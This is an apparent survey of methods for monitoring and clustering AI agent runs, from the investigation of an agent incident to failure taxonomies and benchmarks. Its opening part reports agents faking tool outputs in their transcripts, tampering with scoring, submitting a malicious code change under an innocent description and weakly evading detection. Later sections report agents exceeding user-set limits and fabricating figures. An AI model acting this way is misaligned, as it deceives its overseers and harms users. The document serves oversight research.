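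A search for deception missed that some agents were faking the output of tool calls in their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work and added a search specifically for tampering. The new search led to at least 96 confirmed cases, or about 7% of the transcripts, but missed several that the investigators already knew about. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, compared with around 50% in earlier searches with looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

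The investigation used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, far more than in the earlier examples, but many of these transcripts had several million tokens and the models read them repeatedly. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of this analysis.

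#### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators could check only a small part of the agents' work, and they expect it contains errors they missed. One agent had overlooked a large amount of data when it made a draft chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

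GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident and ran about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. They could have partly checked its analysis by repeating some of the searches with another developer's model.

Incomplete records left some questions open. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents had communicated outside the main message board. The investigators found no successful attempts to delete messages or rewrite earlier parts of a transcript, but a successful attempt might have left no trace. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12.

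The searches found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by humans. A few stronger examples could still exist, and reading a random sample by hand would probably not have shown whether they do.

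## Taxi, which clusters steps without reading every run

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent $300 on every transcript, which a company that runs agents all day can't do. Taxi, a system for such companies, embeds and clusters individual steps of runs and lets people search their text directly, so most of the analysis doesn't need a language model to read the runs.

Dar developed Taxi at Rival, a software security company, and describes it in a technical report that has not been peer reviewed. Rival uses Taxi on its own agents. The company has not released the code, so outsiders can't yet test Dar's claims. He says it will release the code if there is enough interest.

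He argues that tools such as Docent need a language model to read every run, or a sample of runs if reading them all costs too much. At production volumes, he says, reading everything is too slow and expensive, and a sample covers too little. At Hodoscope's cost of 0.3 cents per step, summarizing a million steps would cost about $3,000. That is a serious expense for a company whose agents take a million steps a day, but many evaluators could afford it once. The largest collection in Dar's report has 87,140 steps, which would cost about $260. His argument is therefore much stronger for continuous monitoring than for a single benchmark.

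### Assigning steps to categories

Taxi sorts steps into a taxonomy, which is a tree of named categories. It has three ways of assigning a step to a category, and Dar compares them with using an ordinary language model:

| Method | Cost per step | Cost of changing the categories | Coverage | What defines a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | Low, paid once | Low | Full | Closeness of embeddings |
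| Text pattern | None | Low | Partial | Exact form of the text |
| Small decision model | Medium | Run the model again | Full | A written definition |
| Ordinary language model | High | Run the model again | Full | A written definition |

With the first method, Taxi embeds each step once and assigns it to the nearest centroid. As in k-means, every embedded step gets a category, so a new kind of behavior can go unnoticed in an existing category.

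A text pattern describes the form of a string, such as "timeout" followed by a number. Taxi tries the patterns at each level in order and stops at the first match, so a search for passwords in a test file could count as "searching" or "working with tests", depending on which pattern comes first. Steps that match no pattern stay unassigned. Patterns also match text regardless of its meaning. In an example from Dar, a pattern for claims that a program has sanitized its input (made it harmless) would also match a warning that the sanitizing function stops only one type of attack.

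A decision model can tell these two statements apart at a lower cost than an ordinary language model. It takes a text and a fixed question, and returns a choice or a yes/no answer with a probability, but no explanation. TypeSafe AI announced one such model, Jev, in September 2026. Taxi gives such a model a step, the category definitions, and the option "None of these". If the model chooses that option or has low confidence, the step stays in the broader category above. "Full" coverage in the table therefore means that Taxi runs the model on every step, even if some steps don't end up in a specific category. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* cautions that users must still evaluate the model's accuracy on their own tasks. Dar calls this part of Taxi experimental and says he hasn't tested it across the full system.

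One tree can combine all three methods, although categories that share a parent must use the same method. For example, a pattern could select the steps that call a search tool, and a decision model could then sort only those. If 5% of a million steps match the pattern, the decision model makes 50,000 decisions instead of a million.

Taxi assigns steps from new runs to the existing categories, which can become outdated as the agents change. With text patterns, an analyst would notice this because a growing share of steps would go unassigned. Nearest-centroid assignment makes the problem harder to notice because every new step still gets a category.

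### Building the taxonomy

The simplest way to build a taxonomy in Taxi is to run k-means once and have a language model name each cluster without seeing the others. Dar also describes a longer procedure, in which a coding agent examines each clustering and can revise it.

The coding agent starts by reading random steps and a list of several hundred distinctive words. The list uses TF-IDF, a standard measure that in its basic form is

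$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d)=\text{tf}(t,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where tf(*t*, *d*) is the number of times word *t* occurs in text *d*, *N* is the number of texts, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text scores zero, however common it is.

The coding agent then proposes clusters, typically 8 to 30 at the top level. For each cluster, it reads steps close to the centroid, steps at the edge, and a varied sample. The central steps show what the cluster is mainly about, and the edge steps show whether the rest fits. For example, if the central steps all search for functions that check user input but the edge steps read license files, the coding agent would split the cluster. Taxi flags two clusters as possible duplicates if their centroids have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and the coding agent compares their steps before merging them.

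The coding agent names the clusters only after settling them, and it names them all together so that the names have a similar level of detail and make the differences clear. It then presents the tree for review, with each cluster's size and a note of anything it dropped or left broad. Publishing the tree creates a new version, and Taxi assigns every step in the project to a cluster.

Reading the edges is a sensible precaution, but Dar gives no figures to support his claim that the longer procedure is substantially more precise than a single k-means pass. The coding agent also has no score to optimize, so two attempts could produce quite different trees. In large collections, k-means may use only a sample of the steps to place the centroids, and a behavior rare in that sample is unlikely to get its own cluster.

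### Five cases from production

Dar reports five problems that Rival's users used Taxi to find. In one, a search tool wrongly returned "no matches found" for valid patterns. The agents tried something else and often still finished the task, but a cluster of similar failed searches revealed the fault. In another, agents had investigated material outside the limits the user had set. In a third, agents used thousands of steps looking up the same unchanging fact about the company's infrastructure.

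The other two cases were a tool missing from the agents' environment and an expired credential that caused authentication failures in many runs. A search for common error messages would probably have found both without any clusters. The first three are better examples of discovery because each could occur without causing an error or a failed task.

The five cases are anecdotes, as Dar says. He doesn't report how many clusters the users read without finding anything, or which problems they discovered later by other means. Most of the cases came from the simple k-means pass, so they provide little evidence for the longer procedure.

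### Errors that four agents shared

The most detailed demonstration uses SastBench, a benchmark based on static analysis tools. These tools scan source code for possible vulnerabilities without running it. Most of their warnings, called findings, are false alarms, so an agent has to read the code behind each one and decide whether the vulnerability is real.

*SastBench* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) combines 299 real vulnerabilities from a public database with 2,438 assumed false alarms, which make up 89% of the benchmark. To collect the false alarms, Feiglin and Dar ran a free scanner on the same projects and excluded findings in the same function or category as a known vulnerability. They assumed the remaining findings were false without checking each one by hand. They cite a report in which 91% of 2,166 such warnings were noise. If the other 9% were real and the same share applied here, about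 220 of the supposed false alarms would be real vulnerabilities. The exclusions should reduce that number, but nobody has measured by how much.

For the Taxi demonstration, Dar analyzed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on all 2,737 findings. The four agents had the same tools and a limit of 20 steps per run. The collection has 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps, or about eight per run.

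All four agents were wrong on 574 findings. If each agent had made errors independently at its own rate, the expected number would be

$$2737\cdot e_1e_2e_3e_4\approx 120$$

where $e_1$ to $e_4$ are the four error rates. An error rate of about 46% for each agent would produce this number.

Dar then searched the paths of the files the agents had read and found that 265 of the 574 shared errors came from a single project written in PHP, a language for web applications. SastBench labels only 5% of this project's findings as real vulnerabilities, but the agents called 58% of them vulnerable. The code the agents cited does look exploitable. For example, it inserts text from web requests directly into database commands. Dar suggests that the labels may be wrong, or that SastBench may count a vulnerability as a false alarm if it existed before a given version of the code.

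The project contributes 803 findings from 42 versions of its code, so the same questionable code could appear many times, and the 265 errors may come from far fewer distinct problems. This also casts doubt on an earlier check by Feiglin and Dar, who read "a handful" of findings that every model got wrong and concluded that the labels were correct. A sample that small could easily have missed the problem, especially one concentrated in a single project.

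Removing the project left 309 shared errors, when about 65 were expected. That is about 4.8 times the expected number, roughly the same ratio as before the removal. The project accounts for nearly half of the shared errors, but it doesn't explain why the agents tended to be wrong together.

A likely reason is that some findings are harder than others. Suppose every agent has an 80% chance of error on 40% of the findings and a 20% chance on the rest. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, all four will be wrong on about 16.5% of the findings. Each agent's overall error rate is 44%, so the calculation above would predict only 3.7%. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore produce 4.4 times as many shared errors as expected. Further wrong labels would also add shared errors, because four agents that correctly identify a mislabeled vulnerability all count as wrong.

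Dar found the PHP project with a text search and a count, not with clusters, so anyone with a searchable database of runs could have done the same.

### Two taxonomies of the same steps

Dar built two taxonomies from the SastBench steps. The first uses only text patterns and has 29 categories at the lowest level. It divides steps by tool and then by what the agent says it is doing, such as tracing where data comes from or recovering from an error. It also separates steps by the files they target, and verdicts by their justification.

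The second taxonomy also starts with patterns for the tools, but below that level it uses k-means on the embeddings, which gives 36 categories. These clusters mostly group steps by what the code is about, such as database queries, web forms or container settings. The second taxonomy would put a step that checks for protections in a database query with other database steps, whereas the first would group it with other checks for protections. Hodoscope's step summaries leave out project vocabulary to avoid grouping by subject, while Taxi embeds the steps as they are. A later section covers the general problem of separating subject from behavior.

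Grouping by subject can still be useful. Dar grouped runs outside the PHP project by the subject of their verdict step. The agents were right about a quarter of the time on findings about attacks through web pages and about network encryption, but nearly 90% of the time on code they identified as third-party or not used in production. Removing the three largest code versions from each subject changed its accuracy by at most two percentage points, so a few unusual versions don't explain the gap.

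The accuracy figures, though, mostly reflect how often the agents said "vulnerable". They said it in 88% of verdicts on web-page code. If 10% of those findings were real and the verdicts had no relation to the truth, accuracy would be 0.88 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.90, or about 20%. The actual accuracy is only slightly higher. The high accuracy on third-party and non-production code is partly circular, because an agent that describes code this way has usually decided to dismiss the finding, and dismissing a finding is usually right in a benchmark where 89% of findings count as false alarms.

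### Whether the task or the model shapes behavior

Once each step has a category, an analyst can represent a run by how many steps it has in each one. Dar compared these counts using cosine similarity:

| Pair of runs | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two models on the same finding | 0.58 |
| One model on two different findings | 0.29 |
| Unrelated runs | 0.23 |

Dar concludes that the task shapes an investigation more than the model does. This is plausible, but the result depends on how the categories are defined. Suppose one run has three steps reading program files, one search and one verdict, while another has three steps reading page templates, one search and one verdict. If reading program files and reading templates are separate categories, the similarity is 2/11, or 0.18. If they are one category, it is 1. Some of Dar's behavior categories describe the type of file, which probably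 makes runs on different findings look less alike than the agents' strategies are.

The comparison also lacks a baseline for how similar one model's repeated attempts at the same finding would be, because each agent attempted each finding at most once. If their similarity were 0.60, the choice of model would hardly matter, but at 0.90 it would matter a lot.

When two models reached opposite verdicts on a finding, their behavior was almost as similar as when they agreed, with a difference of 0.022 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.034). On one finding about container settings, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same vulnerability pattern, but one called the finding a vulnerability and the other called it a false alarm. A taxonomy of investigation steps can't explain disagreements like this, because the models differ in how they judge the evidence.

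Dar used a decision model to study those judgments. The model classified 1,546 "vulnerable" verdicts by whether the agent had shown how an attacker's input could reach the flagged code. Verdicts that showed such a path were correct 18% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Since about 11% of all findings are real, a "vulnerable" verdict without a path was no better than picking a finding at random. Any errors in SastBench's labels would affect these figures, and Dar doesn't report how often people agreed with the decision model's answers.

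He also had a decision model look for local mistakes in 11,760 sampled steps. To keep the categories from reflecting subject matter, he masked file names and told the system not to group steps by project, language or type of vulnerability. The system sorted the 594 most suspicious steps into 28 categories, in four families. In one family, the agent drew a conclusion from a failed or empty search, for example by claiming to have "confirmed the vulnerability". This happened in 3.1 to 5.6 of every 1,000 steps by the Gemini models and DeepSeek, and in none of Claude's sampled steps. But if the sample was divided evenly among the models, 3.1 per 1,000 is only about nine steps.

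### Runs as state machines

Categories also make it possible to study the order of steps. A state machine is a set of states with transitions between them. Each category becomes a state, and each run becomes a path from one state to the next. The analyst estimates the probability of a transition from *a* to *b* as

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ follows } a}{\text{number of times any step follows } a}$$

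Suppose one run is "read, search, read, verdict" and another is "read, read, verdict". Of the four steps that follow a "read", one is a search, one is another read and two are verdicts, so the estimated probabilities are 25%, 25% and 50%.

Dar drew a state machine for each agent on SastBench. Gemini 3 Pro often alternated between locating code and reading code outside the flagged location. Gemini 2.5 Pro often made consecutive attempts to recover from an error. Claude and DeepSeek tended to consult the vulnerability-pattern tool just before their verdicts, which the Gemini models rarely did.

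Such a diagram shows only which step tends to follow which, so it could mislead if the next step also depends on earlier ones. Dar checked this on runs he had not used to build the model. Knowing the current category reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, roughly the difference between 18 and 10 equally likely options. Knowing the previous category as well reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. But the 87,140 steps provide, on average, fewer than four examples of each of the 29³ (24,389) possible sequences of three categories, so the check might not detect a dependence that involves uncommon sequences. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also builds a state machine from clustered steps, and it requires testing whether the next step depends only on the current one and how well the model fits the runs.

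The state machines also helped Dar find runs worth reading. Runs that reached the 20-step limit had 2.1 to 2.9 times the usual share of searches for the definition of a symbol, such as a function name. He suggests fixing the search tool rather than the model. The runs with the least likely transitions were less revealing, since most of them examined test files, templates or settings and ended with a correct dismissal.

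*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) built state machines without embeddings, using only tool names and simple text rules to label the steps in twelve datasets. The machines had between 7 and 43 states, and the software built them in milliseconds. Features based on the states predicted failure with an AUC of up to 0.94. A state machine would probably predict errors less well on SastBench, where agents with opposite verdicts had often taken the same steps.

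Cho and colleagues also built one machine from the runs of four models on a customer-service benchmark, and it could reproduce every transition in each model's test runs. They take this as evidence that the tools and instructions shape behavior more than the model does, which would fit Dar's similarity figures. But the machine includes transitions from all four models, so one would expect a similar result even if the models behaved differently. Two models could also use the same transitions at very different rates. *Agent trajectories as programs*, discussed in the Hodoscope section, found that coding agents' habits were distinctive enough to identify them.

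The method discards a transition that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way to leave a state. This simplifies the diagram, but an analyst looking for rare behavior may want to read those steps.

### Clustering many chains of thought

The closest earlier work that Dar cites concerns chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Global CoT analysis* (Tyagi, Ivanova and colleagues, January 2026) generated about 1,000 chains of thought for a single prompt and clustered the steps across all of them. As in Taxi, each cluster became a point in a graph and each chain of thought became a path. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues) had already grouped reasoning steps into the states of a similar model.

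The first version of Tyagi and colleagues' method merged any two steps that were sufficiently similar. This produced large clusters in which the first and last steps had almost nothing in common, much as a word ladder turns "cold" into "warm" through "cord", "card" and "ward". They fixed this by requiring every pair of steps in a cluster to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. A language model then judged borderline cases, and the method merged a group of clusters only if the model had approved most of the possible pairs. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) clusters reasoning steps with a looser rule that requires an average similarity of 0.55 between the members of two clusters.

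To test whether the clusters preserved useful information, Tyagi and colleagues took about 100 unfinished chains of thought for each prompt and had the model complete each one 150 times. They used the graph to predict how often the completions would reach the correct answer. Across six test puzzles, the graph's predictions had the lowest average error. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well after reading 20 complete examples. Similar methods without clusters did worse than always guessing 50%. However, none of the methods was very accurate, and the methods without clusters did better than the graph on the unfinished chains with the most uncertain outcomes.

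On one puzzle, the researchers also gave Gemini all 1,000 examples, which cost about $280. Its predictions were slightly worse than when it had only 20. This result comes from one puzzle and one model, but it suggests that clustering has benefits besides saving money, since a model that can read a whole collection may still use it poorly.

For a broader view, Tyagi and colleagues grouped reasoning by strategy. They first had a language model label each chain of thought, but the results were unreliable, and matching keywords worked better. A strong model read about 100 examples and listed the main strategies with typical words for each, and a text search for those words then labeled all 1,000. On a question about converting a number to binary, the labels showed the reasoning model switching back and forth between two methods to check its work. Text patterns captured what the model was doing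 in these chains of thought, as they did for the agents on SastBench.

Using one prompt at a time also keeps the clusters from simply separating one task from another, as they can in Taxi, because all the chains of thought concern the same problem. *Divergent Paths* likewise clusters agent runs one task at a time, with up to 50 runs per task. However, a category from one task has no direct equivalent in another, so an analyst can't easily count how often a behavior occurs across a whole benchmark.

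*SliceGraph* (2026) reports that sentence embeddings blur the distinctions between different routes to an answer, even within a single problem. It instead compares chains of thought using the model's internal activity, which most evaluators of commercial agents can't see.

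## Clustering written explanations of failures

Taxi and most of the methods before it cluster what agents did, but another approach clusters explanations of why they failed. A language model reads each failed run and writes a short explanation, and the next stage groups the explanations without going back to the transcripts. Docent's recursive failure clustering works this way. Like Hodoscope's summaries, the explanations can leave out the project so that they aren't grouped by project.

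The weakness of this approach is that each explanation is a guess about a cause, and the grouping stage doesn't check whether the guess is right. For example, if 40 runs fail because a login expired halfway through, the model might explain each one as some version of "the agent gave up too soon". These explanations would form a tight cluster with a clear name, and the developer would rewrite the agent's instructions instead of renewing the login. Random mistakes would scatter across clusters, but a mistake that the model makes repeatedly produces a cluster that looks like a real failure mode. The approach's value therefore depends on how well someone has checked the explanations.

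### Robot failures explained from video

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) applies the approach to robots and vehicles. Each recording has a known moment of failure, such as a collision or a dropped pot, but most failed agent runs do not.

The method starts at the frame where the failure happens and moves backward through the video, keeping a frame only if its embedding differs enough from the last one it kept. It then does the same going forward, to capture the aftermath. A vision-language model then describes the scene in the kept frames and infers a plausible cause.

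A second model reads the explanations and proposes categories, so this stage needs no embeddings. Because the categories depend on how the prompt is worded, the model rephrases the prompt several times, and each version produces its own taxonomy. Another call combines these taxonomies into one by merging overlapping categories and settling the boundaries between categories. Finally, the model assigns each explanation to the categories that fit and flags explanations that fit none as outliers, which may be rare or new kinds of failure.

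Gupta and colleagues used three collections:

| Collection | Contents | Expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 100 simulated and 30 real videos of robots doing kitchen tasks | A reason for each failure and eight failure modes |
| Nexar | 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers | None |
| Indoor navigation | Collisions of a simulated robot in an office building | None |

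On RoboFail, another model judged whether each explanation agreed with the expert's. The best explainer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 76% of the simulated videos and 57% of the real ones. The other 24% and 43% went into clustering with wrong explanations.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each model's explanations and the experts' explanations. The results on the real videos show why clustering can't filter out the wrong ones:

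| Model | Average cosine similarity | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0.693 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.689 | 33% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.677 | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.631 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.628 | 57% |

The model with the most correct explanations had the lowest similarity, and the model with the highest was right only 13% of the time. Two explanations can share most of their words but describe failures that need different repairs, such as "the robot dropped the pot because its grip was loose" and "the robot dropped the pot because its arm hit the shelf."

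To test the taxonomy itself, the researchers had a model rate the similarity $S_{ij}$ between each discovered category *i* and each expert failure mode *j*, from 0 to 1. With *L* discovered categories and *N* expert modes, they computed

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_i\max_j S_{ij},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\max_i S_{ij}$$

Precision is high if every discovered category closely matches some expert mode, and coverage is high if every expert mode closely matches some discovered category. The main baseline was BERTopic, which clusters embeddings of the same explanations and describes each cluster with keywords.

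| Method | Precision | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic with model-written names | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| One candidate taxonomy (average of four) | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Reconciled taxonomy | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

A single candidate taxonomy did slightly worse overall than BERTopic with model-written names, so the advantage comes from reconciling several candidates. But these scores are based only on the categories' descriptions, not on which failures each category contains. One BERTopic cluster had the keywords "bread", "slice" and "toaster", and another had "remote", "laptop" and "television", so they seem to group failures by the objects in the scene. A model named these clusters "Robot action errors" and "Flawed robot plans", and BERTopic with names like these scored 0.875 on coverage.

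The assignment step is a better test of membership, with an F1 score of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for assigning each explanation to the category with the closest embedding. The 85.5% is higher than the share of explanations that were correct (76%), possibly because a wrong explanation can still be put in the right category, for example if it attributes a failed grasp to the wrong object. But Gupta and colleagues don't specify whether the reference labels describe the videos or only the explanations. If the labels describe only the explanations, putting an incorrect explanation in the category that matches its text would count as a success.

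The driving categories, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, closely resemble a typology from the US Department of Transportation. This is reassuring, but the models probably learned common crash types from their training data and might have proposed similar categories for almost any set of crash videos.

The most useful evidence comes from the navigation robot. The researchers collected 40,000 more training samples in places that matched the failure modes, such as areas with featureless walls or thin objects. Further training with these samples reduced the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%. The categories clearly helped the researchers find where the robot needed practice, although a map of its earlier crashes might have done so without any explanations. The researchers warn that vision-language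 models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations, and suggest checking causes in simulation.

### Adding a description of the error to the embedding

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies failures on single questions, where an explanation is easier to check. Its system, ProbeLLM, starts from benchmark questions and generates new ones, concentrating on areas where the tested model often fails. It uses only questions with verifiable answers.

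Embedding the questions alone would group the failures by subject, so two chemistry questions would be close together even if the model had confused two units in one and invented a fact in the other. To avoid this, GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error. ProbeLLM then embeds

$$z(x)=\text{emb}(x\,\|\,\text{error}(x))$$

where *x* is the question, error(*x*) is the description, and the double bar means that one text follows the other.

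The question is still part of the text, so its subject still affects the clusters. The simplified model from the Clio section treats an embedding as a weighted average of unrelated parts. In that model, if the question and the error description are equally long, two failures with the same subject but different errors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and so do two failures with the same error but different subjects. If the question is twice as long as the error description, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the clusters will mostly follow the subject again.

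Some of ProbeLLM's clusters seem to be organized by subject. One of the clusters for GPT-5.2 is about hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures of advanced models are increasingly limited to niche fields. That may be true, but the embedding also includes the question text, which would make such clusters more likely. Clustering the error descriptions alone would help to distinguish the two explanations.

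ProbeLLM groups the embeddings with HDBSCAN. For the five tested models with reported figures, this left between 32% and 51% of failures outside any cluster, so the list of failure modes can omit about half of the failures.

To describe a cluster, a language model reads a few failures near the center and others at the edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. For example, in a cluster of failures at counting days, one edge failure might be a question about the number of days between February 20 and March 5, 2024, and its nearest success might be the same question about 2023. The contrast suggests that the problem is the leap day, whereas the failures alone might have led the language model to name the cluster "date arithmetic". Clio also shows its naming model examples from outside the cluster, but these are just nearby examples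 and don't show the boundary between failure and success.

Human reviewers rated the faithfulness of the descriptions 4.3 on average, apparently out of 5. They also agreed with every sampled decision by the model that marked answers right or wrong. This validation is better than in most studies of agent runs, and it was possible because each question has a known answer.

But the reviewers judged only 93.6% of those reference answers correct. When the reference is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, and GPT-5.2 is asked to explain an error that never happened. These false failures make up a larger share of a strong model's failures, because it makes fewer real errors. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 was also the model being tested, and it failed 29% of questions on average. If 6.4% of the references were wrong and each one produced an apparent failure, 22% of its failures (6.4/29) would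 be spurious.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the clusters depend on HDBSCAN's settings by trying 25 combinations of minimum cluster size and another density setting. For every pair of failures that at least one combination put in the same cluster, they measured the share of the 25 combinations that did so. The average share was between 55% and 82%, depending on the tested model.

They conclude that the clusters aren't sensitive to the settings, which is too strong for the low end of that range, where two failures that share a cluster under one setting don't share one under almost half of the others. This may be partly because some settings required at least 15 members per cluster, while the average cluster in the reported examples had only 11 to 14. The test also kept the error descriptions fixed, so it can't show whether they were right or whether another model would have described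 the errors the same way.

### The earliest clear error in a banking task

A failed agent run is harder to explain than a wrong answer, because it can contain hundreds of steps and several mistakes. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, had to choose one mistake per run. Their benchmark has 100 tasks for junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.4 was the best of the nine models they tested, but it still failed nearly half of the grading criteria. They analyzed its failed runs in three stages:

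1. A language model finds the earliest step where the agent did something clearly wrong and describes the mistake freely.
2. People review a grouping of these descriptions and settle on a few categories, with rules for what each one includes and excludes.
3. A language model assigns each description to a category.

The result was four categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
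| Code and formula generation | 41% | Deleting a line that caused an error instead of fixing the problem |
| Reasoning and logic | 27% | Adding cost savings to revenue |
| Retrieval and persistence | 18% | Requesting the same unavailable filing more than ten times |
| Grounding and fabrication | 13% | Entering a made-up offer price as if it were real |

Choosing the earliest error gives the model a clear rule, but it also affects how large each category is. Suppose an agent can't find a company's filing, gives up, and invents the missing figure. The run counts as a retrieval failure, although a banker would probably object more to the invented figure. The 13% is therefore the share of runs in which fabrication came first, and the share with any fabrication could be much higher.

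The rule may also inflate the largest category. GPT-5.4's tool calls returned an error 2.3% of the time, so a run with 100 calls would have a 90% chance of at least one error if errors were independent. Agents recovered from most such errors in the same run, but a model looking for the earliest mistake could still pick one of them, because a crashed script leaves an obvious message in the transcript. Lau and colleagues point out that fabricated data looks correct. They worry that a busy banker could miss it, and a language model reading the transcript could too.

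Human reviewers in the second stage can improve the categories, but they can't correct an explanation based on the wrong step unless they go back to the run. The third stage also classifies the explanation rather than the run, so the mistake carries through to the percentages. Lau and colleagues checked their automated grading of the agents' finished work against human graders. They report no similar check of the failure labels, so nobody knows how often a banker would have chosen the same step or category.

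The reasoning category has some separate support. The paper attributes these errors largely to limited expertise, and adding background knowledge about banking to the prompts raised scores significantly. The percentages are best read as a rough guide to what one model could most easily identify as the first error.

### A taxonomy built from one system's runs

In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) automate more of this process. Their method, AdaMAST, reads the runs of one agent system and produces a list of failure codes, each with a name, a definition and the evidence to look for. It succeeds MAST, a fixed list of 14 failure modes that the group had earlier derived from hundreds of annotated runs of multi-agent systems.

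AdaMAST sorts failure codes by what a developer would have to change. System-level codes call for repairs to the software around the agents, role-specific codes call for changes to one agent's role, and domain-specific codes call for more knowledge of the task. These three headings are the same for every system, but models write all the codes under them. The models first study the runs to identify the subject, the agents' roles and recurring signs of trouble. They then propose codes under each heading and remove duplicates and any codes that the runs don't support.

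Before anyone uses the taxonomy, four language models independently label five runs that the method has held back, and then discuss their labels. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of labels and chance would produce 60%, kappa is 0.75. AdaMAST requires an average of at least 0.75 on broad failure areas. If agreement is too low, it merges, adds or renames codes and tries again on other runs, for up to five rounds.

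Cemri and colleagues say this shows only that models can apply the codes consistently, not that the codes are correct. In the example of the expired login, four models could all agree that the agent gave up too soon and still be wrong.

The test of correctness used TRAIL, a set of 117 agent runs that four software engineers had annotated with 20 hand-written error categories. A panel of four different models labeled the runs twice with the same prompts. Its agreement with the engineers was 0.682 when it used AdaMAST's codes and 0.516 when it used TRAIL's categories. When four copies of one model replaced the mixed panel, agreement fell to 0.625, which suggests that using different models helps cancel out some mistakes.

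The induced codes did better, which is surprising because the engineers had used TRAIL's categories. The induced codes may be easier for language models to apply. The comparison depends on a mapping from the new codes to the old categories, and the figures cover only broad areas of failure, so a model could put a run in the right area and still give the wrong reason. Even so, this is the only one of the four studies that compares a taxonomy for agent runs with human labels while keeping the annotators fixed.

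The researchers then tested whether the codes improve agents. On 50 software tasks from SWE-bench, an agent paused at set points to check its recent steps for known failures. They did this with Claude Code and with SWE-agent, another coding agent:

| What the agent used for the check | Claude Code | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 64.0% | 50% |
| Free-form reflection | Not tested | 60% |
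| MAST's fixed list | 67.3% | 68% |
| AdaMAST's codes | 70.7% | 70% |

A list of named failures seems to help more than free-form reflection, but there is little evidence that an induced list beats a fixed one. Results with the two lists differ by one task for SWE-agent and by about 5 successes out of 150 attempts for Claude Code, which attempted each task three times.

A larger test used failure feedback to redesign an agent system for mathematics. The system solved 91.9% of 655 new problems when redesigned using AdaMAST, 89.5% using MAST and 87.9% using free-form feedback. Each method was tested with only one redesign, so part of the difference may come from luck in the search for a better design.

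Better scores also don't prove that the codes explain the original failures. On 17 command-line tasks that one agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed, its failed runs had a median of four failure codes and its successful runs had a median of three. Evidently, an agent can show most of the behaviors that the codes describe and still pass. The codes do carry some information about the outcome, since choosing the run with the fewest codes would pick a successful one 67% of the time, compared with 58% for choosing at random.

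### Fixed and induced vocabularies

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* that the field needs a shared vocabulary, because researchers invent new categories for each study of agents and so findings don't accumulate. Their taxonomy, Act-ONOMY, describes agent behavior in general, not only failures. It has 10 actions, such as planning and retrieval, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. They built it from 565 descriptions of agent behavior in 20 research papers, together with an existing theory of how language agents work.

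Using the same categories made it possible to compare 100 runs from each of three agent systems. SWE-agent and HyperAgent do the same kind of software work, but executing actions made up 29.5% of the labels for SWE-agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent, while reasoning made up 15.7% for SWE-agent and 24.0% for HyperAgent. If a separate taxonomy had been induced for each system, the two might have split these behaviors differently, and the percentages wouldn't be comparable.

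Two of the researchers labeled 20 new descriptions and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. A language model's kappa with one of them was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for sub-actions. But the descriptions were sentences from research papers, which are tidier than transcripts, and the finest categories are the hardest to apply. Gao and colleagues say the finer labels need more validation before people use them for diagnosis.

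In the researchers' own example, a failed run, SWE-agent recognized that it should test its change, noted that it couldn't run the server, and submitted anyway. The researchers looked for this pattern in 32 other runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. If the pattern were unrelated to failure, at least four of the five runs would be failures 17% of the time. The sample is therefore too small to show that submitting without checking is more common in failed runs, even though it is a natural explanation for a failure.

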